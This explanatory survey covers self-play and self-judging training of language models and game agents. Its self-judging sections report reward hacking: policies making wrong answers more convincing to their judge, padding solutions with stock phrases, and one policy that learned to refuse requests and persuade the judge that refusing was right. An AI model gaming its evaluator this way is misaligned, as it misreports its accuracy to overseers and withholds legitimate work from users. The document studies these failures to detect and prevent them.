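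Bailey and colleagues, however, found that when they froze their Conjecturer, the solver soon mastered the kind of theorem it wrote and ran out of material to learn from. The frozen Conjecturer did worse than one trained on the solve rate alone, even though the latter wrote either-or theorems. The results probably differ because the Lean experiment ran for much longer and its Conjecturer was a separate model, so freezing it stopped it from changing at all. In the other three systems, the proposer and solver share one set of weights, so the proposer keeps changing as the solver learns, even when it gets no reward for the difficulty of its problems.

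## Language models that judge their own answers

Most systems described so far relied on a program, such as a Python interpreter or the Lean checker, to decide whether an answer was right. No such program exists for many of the questions people ask language models, and reference answers written by people are expensive. In self-rewarding training, the model answers a question and judges its own answer without a reference solution, and training then makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The judge's approval is a proxy reward for the true objective, a correct or helpful answer.

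In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score them from 0 to 5. They then trained the model to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers had also more than doubled in length, and it gained little in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which involves no self-judging. An earlier version of the model answers prompts that people have already answered, and the new version learns to prefer the human answers to the earlier version's. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 58.1 to 63.2.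 Because the human answer always wins the comparison, the model cannot earn reward by sounding convincing, but it has nothing more to learn once its answers are indistinguishable from the human ones.

Self-judging has since spread. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding, which adds a third role in which the model grades its own judgements, so that its judging improves too. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge during training and that Kimi K2 critiques its own answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

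### A check hidden from the judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what this kind of training does to accuracy. The main experiment used the small model Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. The model had to reply in a fixed format with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low. Each run had two rounds, which worked like this:

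1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training problems.
2. The same model, now acting as the judge, sees a problem, one of the answers and the working that came with it. It gives a score from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. The system pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same problem.
4. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that learns from such pairs, makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

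Zhou then compared the model's final answers on 1,319 other problems with the dataset's correct answers. Neither the judge nor the training process used those correct answers, so the model could not learn to exploit this check.

Over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose on average from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The acceptance rate therefore far overstated how many problems the model solved correctly.

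Training changes the judge along with the policy, so the judge might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

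A control experiment used the same training but rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the accuracy barely changed, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused the inflation. But even with perfect labels, accuracy rose by only 3 points. With its reasoning switched off and so little training, the model could hardly earn more reward by being right, so the easiest way to raise the judge's score was to make its mistakes more convincing.

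In a repeat with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two.

### Judges from other families

A natural precaution is to ask a different model. Zhou had several judges score the answers from before and after self-judged training, and measured the share of wrong answers that each accepted:

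| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of the three runs. Across all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

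If the three panel members had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted $0.91\times0.57\times0.92$, or about 48%, of the wrong answers. It accepted 55%, almost as many as the 57% that Llama accepted alone. It accepted only 64% of the correct answers, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right.

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference solution scores how plausible an answer looks, and that models from different developers rate much the same things as plausible. If so, adding more judges of this kind makes the reward only slightly harder to exploit. When the panel's unanimous approval was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

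### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a fraction $1-m$ of the correct answers and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

$$p=a(1-m)+(1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

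$$p-a=(1-a)f-a\,m\ \le\ 1-a$$

The inequality holds because $f$ is at most 1 and $a\,m$ is never negative. Before training, Qwen3-4B had $a=0.209$, $f=0.651$ and $m=0.036$. The formula gives $0.791\times0.651-0.209\times0.036=0.507$, which matches the measured pass rate of 0.716 minus the accuracy of 0.209. After training, accuracy was 0.202, so the gap could be at most 0.798, and the actual gap was 0.74.

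Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but the inequality is true by arithmetic, since a pass rate cannot exceed 1. Experiments can show how close training pushes the gap to that limit. They can also show whether the accuracy before training gives a reliable limit in advance, which requires that accuracy doesn't fall. The table uses the accuracy before training:

| Setting | Accuracy before | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after |
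|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

The gap was far smaller when the model could reason step by step, which is how developers normally use such models. The main result therefore describes a weak policy that gives many wrong answers, which training can make more convincing. A strong model would show a gap nearly as large only on problems it mostly fails, which are also the problems where developers most want further training to help.

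Even with reasoning on, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept. A small gap therefore means the overall pass rate is roughly right, though the judge may still be unreliable on individual answers. This row comes from a single run.

Before training, a developer can estimate the risk of reward hacking by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate. Zhou found that the higher this product was in a setting, the more badly that setting was later hacked. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to predict which of a judge's known weaknesses a policy will learn to exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training with them.

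### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In the version that worked, the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and could accept only if the two matched. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, although it could see the policy's answer throughout.

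A second bound applies if the judge reaches its own answer without any influence from the policy's. It then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it judged without seeing the policy's answer, so the limit is 7%. The judge told to solve the problem had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so it cannot have been solving the problems independently. Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer anchors the judge's verdict.

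Reduced anchoring may not account for all of the improvement, because the two judges differed in more than the order of their steps. The ordinary judge had to give its score before its explanation and was limited to 256 tokens (word pieces) in total, so it had little room to calculate. The other judge must have had room to calculate, since the same model got only 21% of the problems right as a policy with its reasoning off. The remedy also replaces a score with a strict matching rule.

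Three training runs also used the remedy as the reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted that answer only if it matched its own. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. Like the agreement rewards in some proposer-solver training, this reward can still favour a wrong answer if the judge and the policy make the same mistake.

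The judge must also be able to solve the task. In a programming experiment with no training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs per problem and a judge picked the one it judged best. Zhou measured how far the judge's approval of its picks exceeded the rate at which they passed hidden tests. This gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23 when an 8-billion-parameter judge committed to its own solution before judging. The same step raised the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 when the small model judged its own programs, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong.

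### A collapse late in training

For a policy that can reason, getting more answers right is at first a better way to earn approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and let it write out full solutions. After each solution, the current version of the same model was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as in a comparison run that based the reward on the true answers.

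With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

This result also shows the limits of the bound, which depends on current accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the gap can be at most 0.1, but the possible gap grows if accuracy falls during training. Accuracy stayed roughly constant in Zhou's runs, so accuracy before training was a good guide to the possible gap, but this may not hold in a longer run.

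Showing the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and 1% was enough to prevent the collapse with only a slight loss of accuracy. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. Using the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" as the reward may also help. Suppose a correct solution gets a 95% chance of "Yes" and a persuasive wrong one gets 99%. The wrong one then earns 0.04 more on an ordinary prompt. If the evaluator sees the true answer and gives the wrong solution a 0.1% chance of "Yes", that solution earns about 6.9 less than the correct one. With true answers on 1% of prompts, the wrong solution's average loss of 0.069 outweighs its average gain of 0.041, so the correct solution earns more overall. If the reward were the probability itself, the wrong solution would still earn more, with an average gain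 of about 0.04 against a loss of about 0.01.

That arithmetic is only an illustration, and the 1% figure comes from one small model on one set of easy problems. Still, a developer with no labels could probably check one answer in a hundred by hand.

Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of reward hacking when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics with a 27-billion-parameter judge that had no reference answers. They first calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8, for example, should be correct. Training with this judge raised accuracy on the MATH500 problems from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the true answers gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.9%.

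Here the judge was a much larger model than the policy, so this is not strictly self-judging. The judge is also the company's own product. The run lasted only 100 steps, which may be too short for the kind of collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw. The judge was overconfident on problems that the policy mostly failed. It gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. That fits Zhou's finding that self-judging is most vulnerable where accuracy is low.

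### Tasks with no answer to check

An essay or a piece of advice has no correct answer that could serve as a hidden check. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed self-play studies of language models and found that they concentrated on tasks with checkable answers, so there is little evidence on other tasks. Much of that evidence comes from experiments in which the judge is a separate model.

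*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a substitute for ground truth. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained policies against those judges, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies ended up with the top score from the judge they were trained against, while their score from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it took longer with larger ones.

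Judges that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning could still be fooled, even though the policies trained against them kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b too. Liu and colleagues found that one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse requests and persuade the judge that refusing was right. It did so in all of the roughly 100 answers they inspected. They discovered this only by reading the answers, because the strategy also fooled gpt-oss-120b, the stronger model that was supposed to check the judges. It worked on GPT-4.1 as well, which preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

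Rubrics help judges on fixed examples. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Gpt-oss-120b chose the better answer 50% of the time without a rubric, no better than chance, and 84% of the time with one. But when Liu and colleagues gave rubrics to a judge that didn't reason, policies still learned to exploit it, even though the rubrics had brought its scores closer to those of gpt-oss-120b. A judge's accuracy on fixed examples is therefore a poor predictor of whether a policy trained on its verdicts will learn to exploit it.

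Rentschler and Roberts report a more encouraging result. They trained a model on reading-comprehension questions and added a reward for answers that the evaluator rated as supported by the text. On a separate test, whose passages contradict common knowledge, the model followed the passage 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.8% without the added reward. But its average accuracy on the kinds of question it had trained on was lower with the added reward, at 57.0% compared with 62.1%. The training also rewarded exact matches with the true answers throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the evaluator's ratings alone would have been enough.

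Zhou's remedy does not apply directly to essays, because two good essays on the same subject won't match. Zhou suggests the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a runnable test before it reads the answer, but leaves this to future work.

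## Cycles in self-play and training against past versions

In a zero-sum game, the rules determine the winner, so an agent cannot earn reward by persuading a judge, as the self-judging models did. But it can still win repeatedly in self-play without improving. A win over one opponent may not carry over to others if the game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

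### Winning every time without improving

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Suppose each version of an agent is an exact best response to the version before it, and the first version always plays rock:

| Version | Move | Payoff against the previous version | Payoff against the one before that | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – | 1 |
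| 2 | Paper | +1 | – | 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Rock | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | Paper | +1 | −1 | 1 |

Version 4 is the same agent as version 1, and every version loses all its games to some opponent. A designer who compares each version only with its predecessor won't see this, because the newer version wins every game. Playing the three moves with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, but this process never reaches that strategy because the best response to a single move is always another single move.

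Self-play works much better when the game is transitive. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that if one rating per agent explains all the results, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against everyone. Self-play then helps by supplying a well-matched opponent. In the Elo system used in chess, the chance of winning, $p$, is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings, and its slope is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so a small gain in skill changes the results about 25 times less against an opponent that the agent already beats 99% of the time than against an equal one.

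### Responding to the average

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, replaces the latest opponent with the average of all past play. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update as

$$\bar\pi_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\pi_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,\mathrm{BR}(\bar\pi_k)$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is the average strategy after $k$ rounds and $\mathrm{BR}$ is the best response to it.

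If the average plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, then rock earns $s-p$ against it, paper earns $r-s$ and scissors earns $p-r$. Suppose both players start with rock, and that when two moves are equally good they choose the one they have played less often:

| Round | New move | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
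| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 0.11 |

After 99 rounds the totals are 34, 32 and 33, and the exploitability is about 0.01. The speed depends on small details. If the players break ties by repeating their last move, the exploitability after ten rounds is 0.3 instead of 0.1.

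Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average approaches an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, provided the best responses are exact. The newest move keeps cycling, and on its own it always has an exploitability of 1, so a trainer who keeps only the latest network loses the benefit of averaging. The trainer can instead store every version and draw one at random for each game, which is how Karthikeyan and Pant produce the average opponent, or train a second network to imitate the average. Averaging the weights of the stored networks would not generally work, because the resulting network need not behave like a mixture of the originals.

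### Separating ratings from cycles

Most games are neither purely transitive nor purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a part that ratings explain and a cyclic part. For a table of $n$ agents, where $A_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s average payoff against agent $j$, the split is

$$A_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+C_{ij},\qquad r_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_{ij}$$

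Each agent's rating $r_i$ is the average of its row, including a zero for playing itself, and the cyclic part $C$ is the part the ratings don't account for. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (2022) applies the same formulas to the log-odds of winning.

Suppose Ann beats Bob in 75% of their games, Bob beats Cat in 75% of theirs, and Cat beats Ann in 60%. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, Ann averages 0.5 against Bob and −0.2 against Cat. Her rating is $(0+0.5-0.2)/3=0.1$. Bob's is 0 and Cat's is −0.1.

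| Match | Payoff to the first player | Ratings part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann against Bob | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bob against Cat | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ann against Cat | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Based on ratings alone, Ann would be expected to beat Cat, but the cyclic part outweighs the difference in their ratings, so Cat is favored. In the cyclic part, each player gains as much against one opponent as she loses against the other, so it cannot raise her overall standing.

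According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), which also gives the size of each part, the split is unique. A table for $m$ agents contains $m(m-1)/2$ separate payoffs, and the cyclic part can vary in $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ independent ways. That is one way for three agents and 4,851 for a hundred agents, whose table contains 4,950 payoffs. Balduzzi and colleagues find that the tables they encounter in practice usually have a much simpler structure than this allows.

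The cyclic part can be nonzero even when no cycle exists. Suppose Ann now beats both Bob and Cat 75% of the time, and Bob beats Cat 75% of the time. The order is clearly Ann, Bob, Cat, but their ratings are 1/3, 0 and −1/3, which predict a payoff of 0.67 for Ann against Cat instead of the actual 0.5. The formula assigns the difference to the cyclic part. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) criticises the method for this problem, which arises because the transitive part must have the form of an Elo score, and proposes a split without that requirement.

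The table can also hide a cycle if an agent is missing. In rock-paper-scissors, a table with only rock and paper would make the game look transitive, with paper as the better player.

### Are strong players less cyclic?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is the strength of a strategy and width is how many strategies of similar strength form cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone, wide in the middle because ordinary players have many styles that counter one another, and narrow again near its upper end because skill decides most games there. If this is right, cycles matter most for an agent that starts from nothing, and one that first learns from human games can avoid much of the problem.

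As part of their argument, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has huge cycles of strategies. Two players could use their early stones to encode identity numbers, then look up both numbers in an agreed table that decides who should win, and the designated loser would resign. Players can send about 1,000 bits this way, which is enough to construct a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody plays like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that the proof does not establish the shape they argue for.

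The main evidence comes from eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards. For each game, the researchers collected about 1,000 programs and played them against each other. The programs searched to different depths, and some tried to lose. The researchers computed an equilibrium over all the programs, put the ones it used into a first cluster, removed them, and repeated the process on the rest. A large cluster means that many programs of similar strength counter one another. In all eight games, the largest clusters were in the middle of the sequence. Data from AlphaStar, a StarCraft II system, showed the same pattern.

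How the researchers made the programs may have contributed to this result. Many of the programs chose at random only when their search could not reach the end of the game. In a tiny game, a deep search usually reaches the end, so the strongest programs had little chance to differ, and the researchers removed duplicates. Czarnecki and colleagues say that their sampling was not guaranteed to be uniform.

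Games played by humans don't have that problem. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a Chinese chess program, analyses more than 10,000 games from an online platform and also finds the strongest cycles at middling ratings. But players at these ratings may be the most numerous, which would make cycles among them easier to find.

Cycles among very strong agents would count against the claim. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters kept growing towards the top. They found a similar pattern in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. They reply that theorists invented these games for study rather than for play, but the claim is hard to test if any counterexample can be dismissed this way. Full-scale poker is popular and also rewards unpredictable play, but they did not measure it. Go is a fairer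 test, and there is evidence against the claim there, because some attackers beat very strong programs but play badly against other opponents.

The claim also affects how many past opponents to keep. In a simulation on the same tables, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a pool of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that beat the pool on average. Training cycled when the pool was small, but above a critical size it reached the strongest program in almost all cases. With rock, paper and scissors all in the pool, for example, none of the three can beat the pool on average, so any newcomer that does must be better than all of them. The critical size differed from game to game. A single opponent was enough in a purely transitive game, while no pool was large enough in a purely cyclic one.

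### Which past versions to train against

Self-play, fictitious play and Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), the population method described earlier, differ in how they weight the stored agents when choosing opponents for the next one. Self-play gives all the weight to the latest agent, fictitious play weights all agents equally, and PSRO uses the equilibrium of the payoff table. Suppose the store contains three copies of "always rock" and one of "always paper". The best response to the equal weighting is paper, so fictitious play trains five more copies of "always paper" before scissors becomes an equally good response. The equilibrium of the payoff table for these four agents is to play paper every time, so PSRO trains scissors in the next run. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that PSRO usually uses an equilibrium but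 can use other weightings.

PSRO can stop too early. Suppose the store contains weak versions of the three moves, such as a "paper" that beats "rock" only 60% of the time. If the three are evenly matched, an equal mixture of them breaks even against each. If that mixture is also an equilibrium of the whole game, no new agent can beat it, so PSRO stops. But a paper that beat rock every time would win more against an opponent who overplays rock.

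Balduzzi and colleagues propose rectified PSRO, which trains each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against the members it beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper trains against rock and gets better at beating it. If agents instead trained against the members that beat them, rock would train against paper and become more like scissors, and the three styles would grow more alike.

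The researchers tested the methods on Blotto, in which players divide ten coins among three areas, and on a related game with continuous choices. Rectified PSRO produced the strongest population over a wide range of training budgets. Ordinary PSRO and fictitious play were about equal, and self-play was the worst, but this comparison counted only self-play's final agent. When the researchers kept all of its earlier versions, self-play slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO and fictitious play on Blotto, so much of its disadvantage there came from discarding those versions. It still came last in the other game. The training budgets also left out the computation needed for the payoff table, which grows with the square of the number of agents. Rectified PSRO also risks filling the population with narrow specialists, each using a trick that works on one opponent.

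### AlphaStar's league

A pool of past versions contains only the strategies that the agent itself has tried. OpenAI Five trained partly against such a pool and still had weaknesses that human players found. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, trained additional agents to look for such weaknesses. Its league had three roles:

- Main agents trained against each other and against frozen members of the league, and met the opponents they found hardest more often. Their job was to do well against everyone.
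- Main exploiters trained against the current main agents. They only had to find a way to beat them, even if it worked on nobody else.
- League exploiters trained against the whole league, to find strategies that its members in general handled badly.

Frozen copies of all three joined the league, so the main agents later had to learn to beat whatever strategies the exploiters had found. Exploiters periodically went back to a network trained on human games and searched again. The separate roles are useful because an exploiter gets its full reward for a risky early attack that only one opponent fails to stop, while an agent that has to beat everyone gains little from it.

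Czarnecki and colleagues analysed the payoff table of 900 agents from the final league. Cycles began to appear as exploiters joined. The designers wanted this, because the cycles are the counter-strategies that the main agents had to learn. The table describes this league more than StarCraft itself. Its earliest agents look weak because every later agent trained to beat them and they never trained to respond. The table also has no data from a league without exploiters, so it cannot show how much exploiters improved the main agents.

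### Pools and fictitious play since 2025

Researchers have recently tried these methods on control problems, where an agent steers a machine instead of choosing from a list of moves. Karthikeyan and Pant combined fictitious play with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point and can represent several good actions at once. In simulated racing, their agent started behind the leader and closed the gap or overtook in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 3 for the strongest alternative. When racing among up to five unfamiliar cars, it crashed in 4 of 20 trials, while the alternative crashed in 11.

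All the methods in this comparison used fictitious play, so the results support the diffusion policy but don't show that fictitious play helps. Two of the other methods, both standard learning algorithms, appeared to reach low exploitability, even though one drove in circles and the other kept leaving the track. The likely reason is that the researchers estimated exploitability by training an opponent, and an opponent that can't drive well can't exploit even a poor policy.

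Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, directly compared ways of choosing training opponents. A controller turned two simulated wind turbines to maximize their power, while an adversary falsified the sensor readings within set limits to reduce it. Some controllers trained only against the latest adversary, some against a pool of all earlier ones, and some against an adversary that was learning at the same time.

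Training against the latest adversary worked best, contrary to what the theory of cycles suggests. In its worst case, the best controller trained this way still produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind, while a controller trained on ordinary random sensor errors produced 39% less. One attack on the latter controller made the rear turbine's power read zero, and the controller responded with turns so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine.

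The same experiment shows the forgetting that pools are meant to prevent. Controllers trained against only the latest adversary became much worse at using accurate sensors, with their lowest point in the fourth round, and later relearned what they had lost. The pool-trained controllers did best with accurate sensors in nearly every round, though they also forgot after the eighth. The researchers picked the best controller from each series after testing them all, which favors a method whose quality fluctuates. They stress that results varied greatly with the random starting point of training, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat.

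### The price of equilibrium play

All these methods aim at a policy that nobody can exploit, but such a policy may win little from weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent must depart from the equal mixture to beat a player who always throws rock. Suppose it plays paper with probability $q$ and otherwise uses the equal mixture. On average, it earns $q$ per round against the rock player but loses $q$ per round to anyone who switches to scissors. If the opponent throws rock only half the time and splits the rest equally, the agent earns $0.25q$ and still risks losing $q$.

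In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) measured this drawback in small poker games and trained an agent to avoid it. The agent sees a record of all completed hands against its current opponent, so it can adapt to that opponent. It trained against a league of its strongest past versions, a larger store of other past versions and a set of hand-written weak players. One of these weak players, the "maniac", raises 95% of the time regardless of its cards.

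In Leduc poker, which uses six cards, the average winnings per hand were:

| Weak opponents | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 used in training | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| 12 held out | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The last column shows the most a player could win from each opponent if it knew that opponent's strategy in advance, averaged across opponents. The equilibrium policy won a little over a quarter of that amount. Against the maniac, it won 0.37 per hand out of a possible 2.37.

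When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, AlphaExploitem's winnings fell to 0.54 against the training opponents and 0.52 against the held-out ones, so about half of its winnings came from adapting. Murgoci and colleagues write that even without the record it outperformed the equilibrium policy on both groups, but in their figures it was marginally behind on the held-out group. The held-out players were variations on the styles used in training, so the test covers only new opponents that resemble the training ones.

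Murgoci and colleagues conclude that this adaptation does not weaken the agent against good players, because the agent nearly broke even against an equilibrium policy. But an agent can break even against an equilibrium policy and still be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equal mixture of the three moves, but has an exploitability of 1. An opponent could play like a maniac until AlphaExploitem adjusted, then exploit the adjustment. None of the weak players in the Leduc test changed its strategy during a match, and the researchers did not train an opponent to exploit the finished agent.

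## Distribution shift caused by other agents

AlphaExploitem's held-out opponents resembled its training opponents, but opponents in real use may be far less familiar. A new opponent can put an agent in situations it has rarely practised, even if the rules stay the same.

### What a new co-player changes

Suppose that agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ while its co-players take actions $b$. The rules, $T$, give the probability of each next state $s'$. For agent $i$, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

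$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\pi_{-i}(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

While the co-players' policy $\pi_{-i}$ stays fixed, this is an ordinary single-agent environment. If the co-players change, $P$ changes although $T$ does not, so the same action in the same state can have a different result. For example, pulling out in front of a car is safe if its driver always brakes, but causes a crash if the driver doesn't. The agent also then meets different states, some of which were rare in training.

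The agent's own policy also affects which states it encounters. For example, a driver who never overtakes gets no practice at judging gaps in oncoming traffic.

An agent's return can change because its co-players change or because the regime changes, and *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) offers a way to separate the two. The paper scores a policy by the setting in which that policy learned, the setting in which its rivals learned, and the setting in which they now meet. In simplified notation, the agent's expected return is $u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i};k)$, where $k$ is the regime. A new co-player changes $\pi_{-i}$ but not $k$, while a new map or a change in a firm's costs changes $k$. Both often change at once, and a test that changes both cannot show which one lowered the return.

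Distribution shift also occurs during training, because every update to one agent changes the environment for the others. These changes are usually small, and the agents can adjust to them because they are still learning. An agent that has stopped learning cannot adjust this way when it encounters agents it did not train with.

The changing opponent still makes training noisy. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this while training language models to play two-player games against themselves. The method keeps a running average of recent results for each game and role, and rewards the model for beating that average. If the second player at tic-tac-toe has lately averaged −0.4, a draw counts as 0.4 above average. The average changes as the opponent improves. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

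### A weakness in one game out of a hundred

Suppose an agent trains against a pool of frozen past versions. One line of play comes up in 1% of its games. The agent wins 10% of those games and 60% of the rest, so its overall win rate is

$$0.01\times0.10+0.99\times0.60=0.595$$

The agent scores 10% against an opponent who always chooses that line and plays it as well as the past versions did, and 50% against an opponent who chooses it in one game out of five.

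Training is unlikely to fix this, and ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. If the agent learned to win 60% of the games in that line too, its overall win rate would rise by only half a percentage point. In a test of 1,000 games against the same pool, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 points, so the designer would not notice the difference.

If the opponents were still learning, they might expose the weakness. They win 90% of the games in which they choose the line, so training should make them choose it more often, which would give the agent more practice against it. But they first have to try the line often enough to learn from it, and they have to gain by choosing it, which isn't guaranteed outside zero-sum games. For example, drivers rarely gain by going the wrong way down a one-way street, so self-play with sensible rewards will rarely produce wrong-way drivers.

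### Is a converged agent safe against anyone?

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, write that in zero-sum games, self-play with a simple measure of success is enough to produce strong play against arbitrary opponents. The best support for this is the equilibrium guarantee described earlier. Written out in full, the argument is:

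1. The game has two players.
2. One player's gain is the other's loss.
3. Training has reached an exact Nash equilibrium.
4. The rules in use are the rules of training.
5. Therefore the agent earns at least the value of the game on average, even against an opponent it has never met.

If all four premises hold, the agent cannot have a weakness like the rare line above, but most uses of self-play violate at least one premise.

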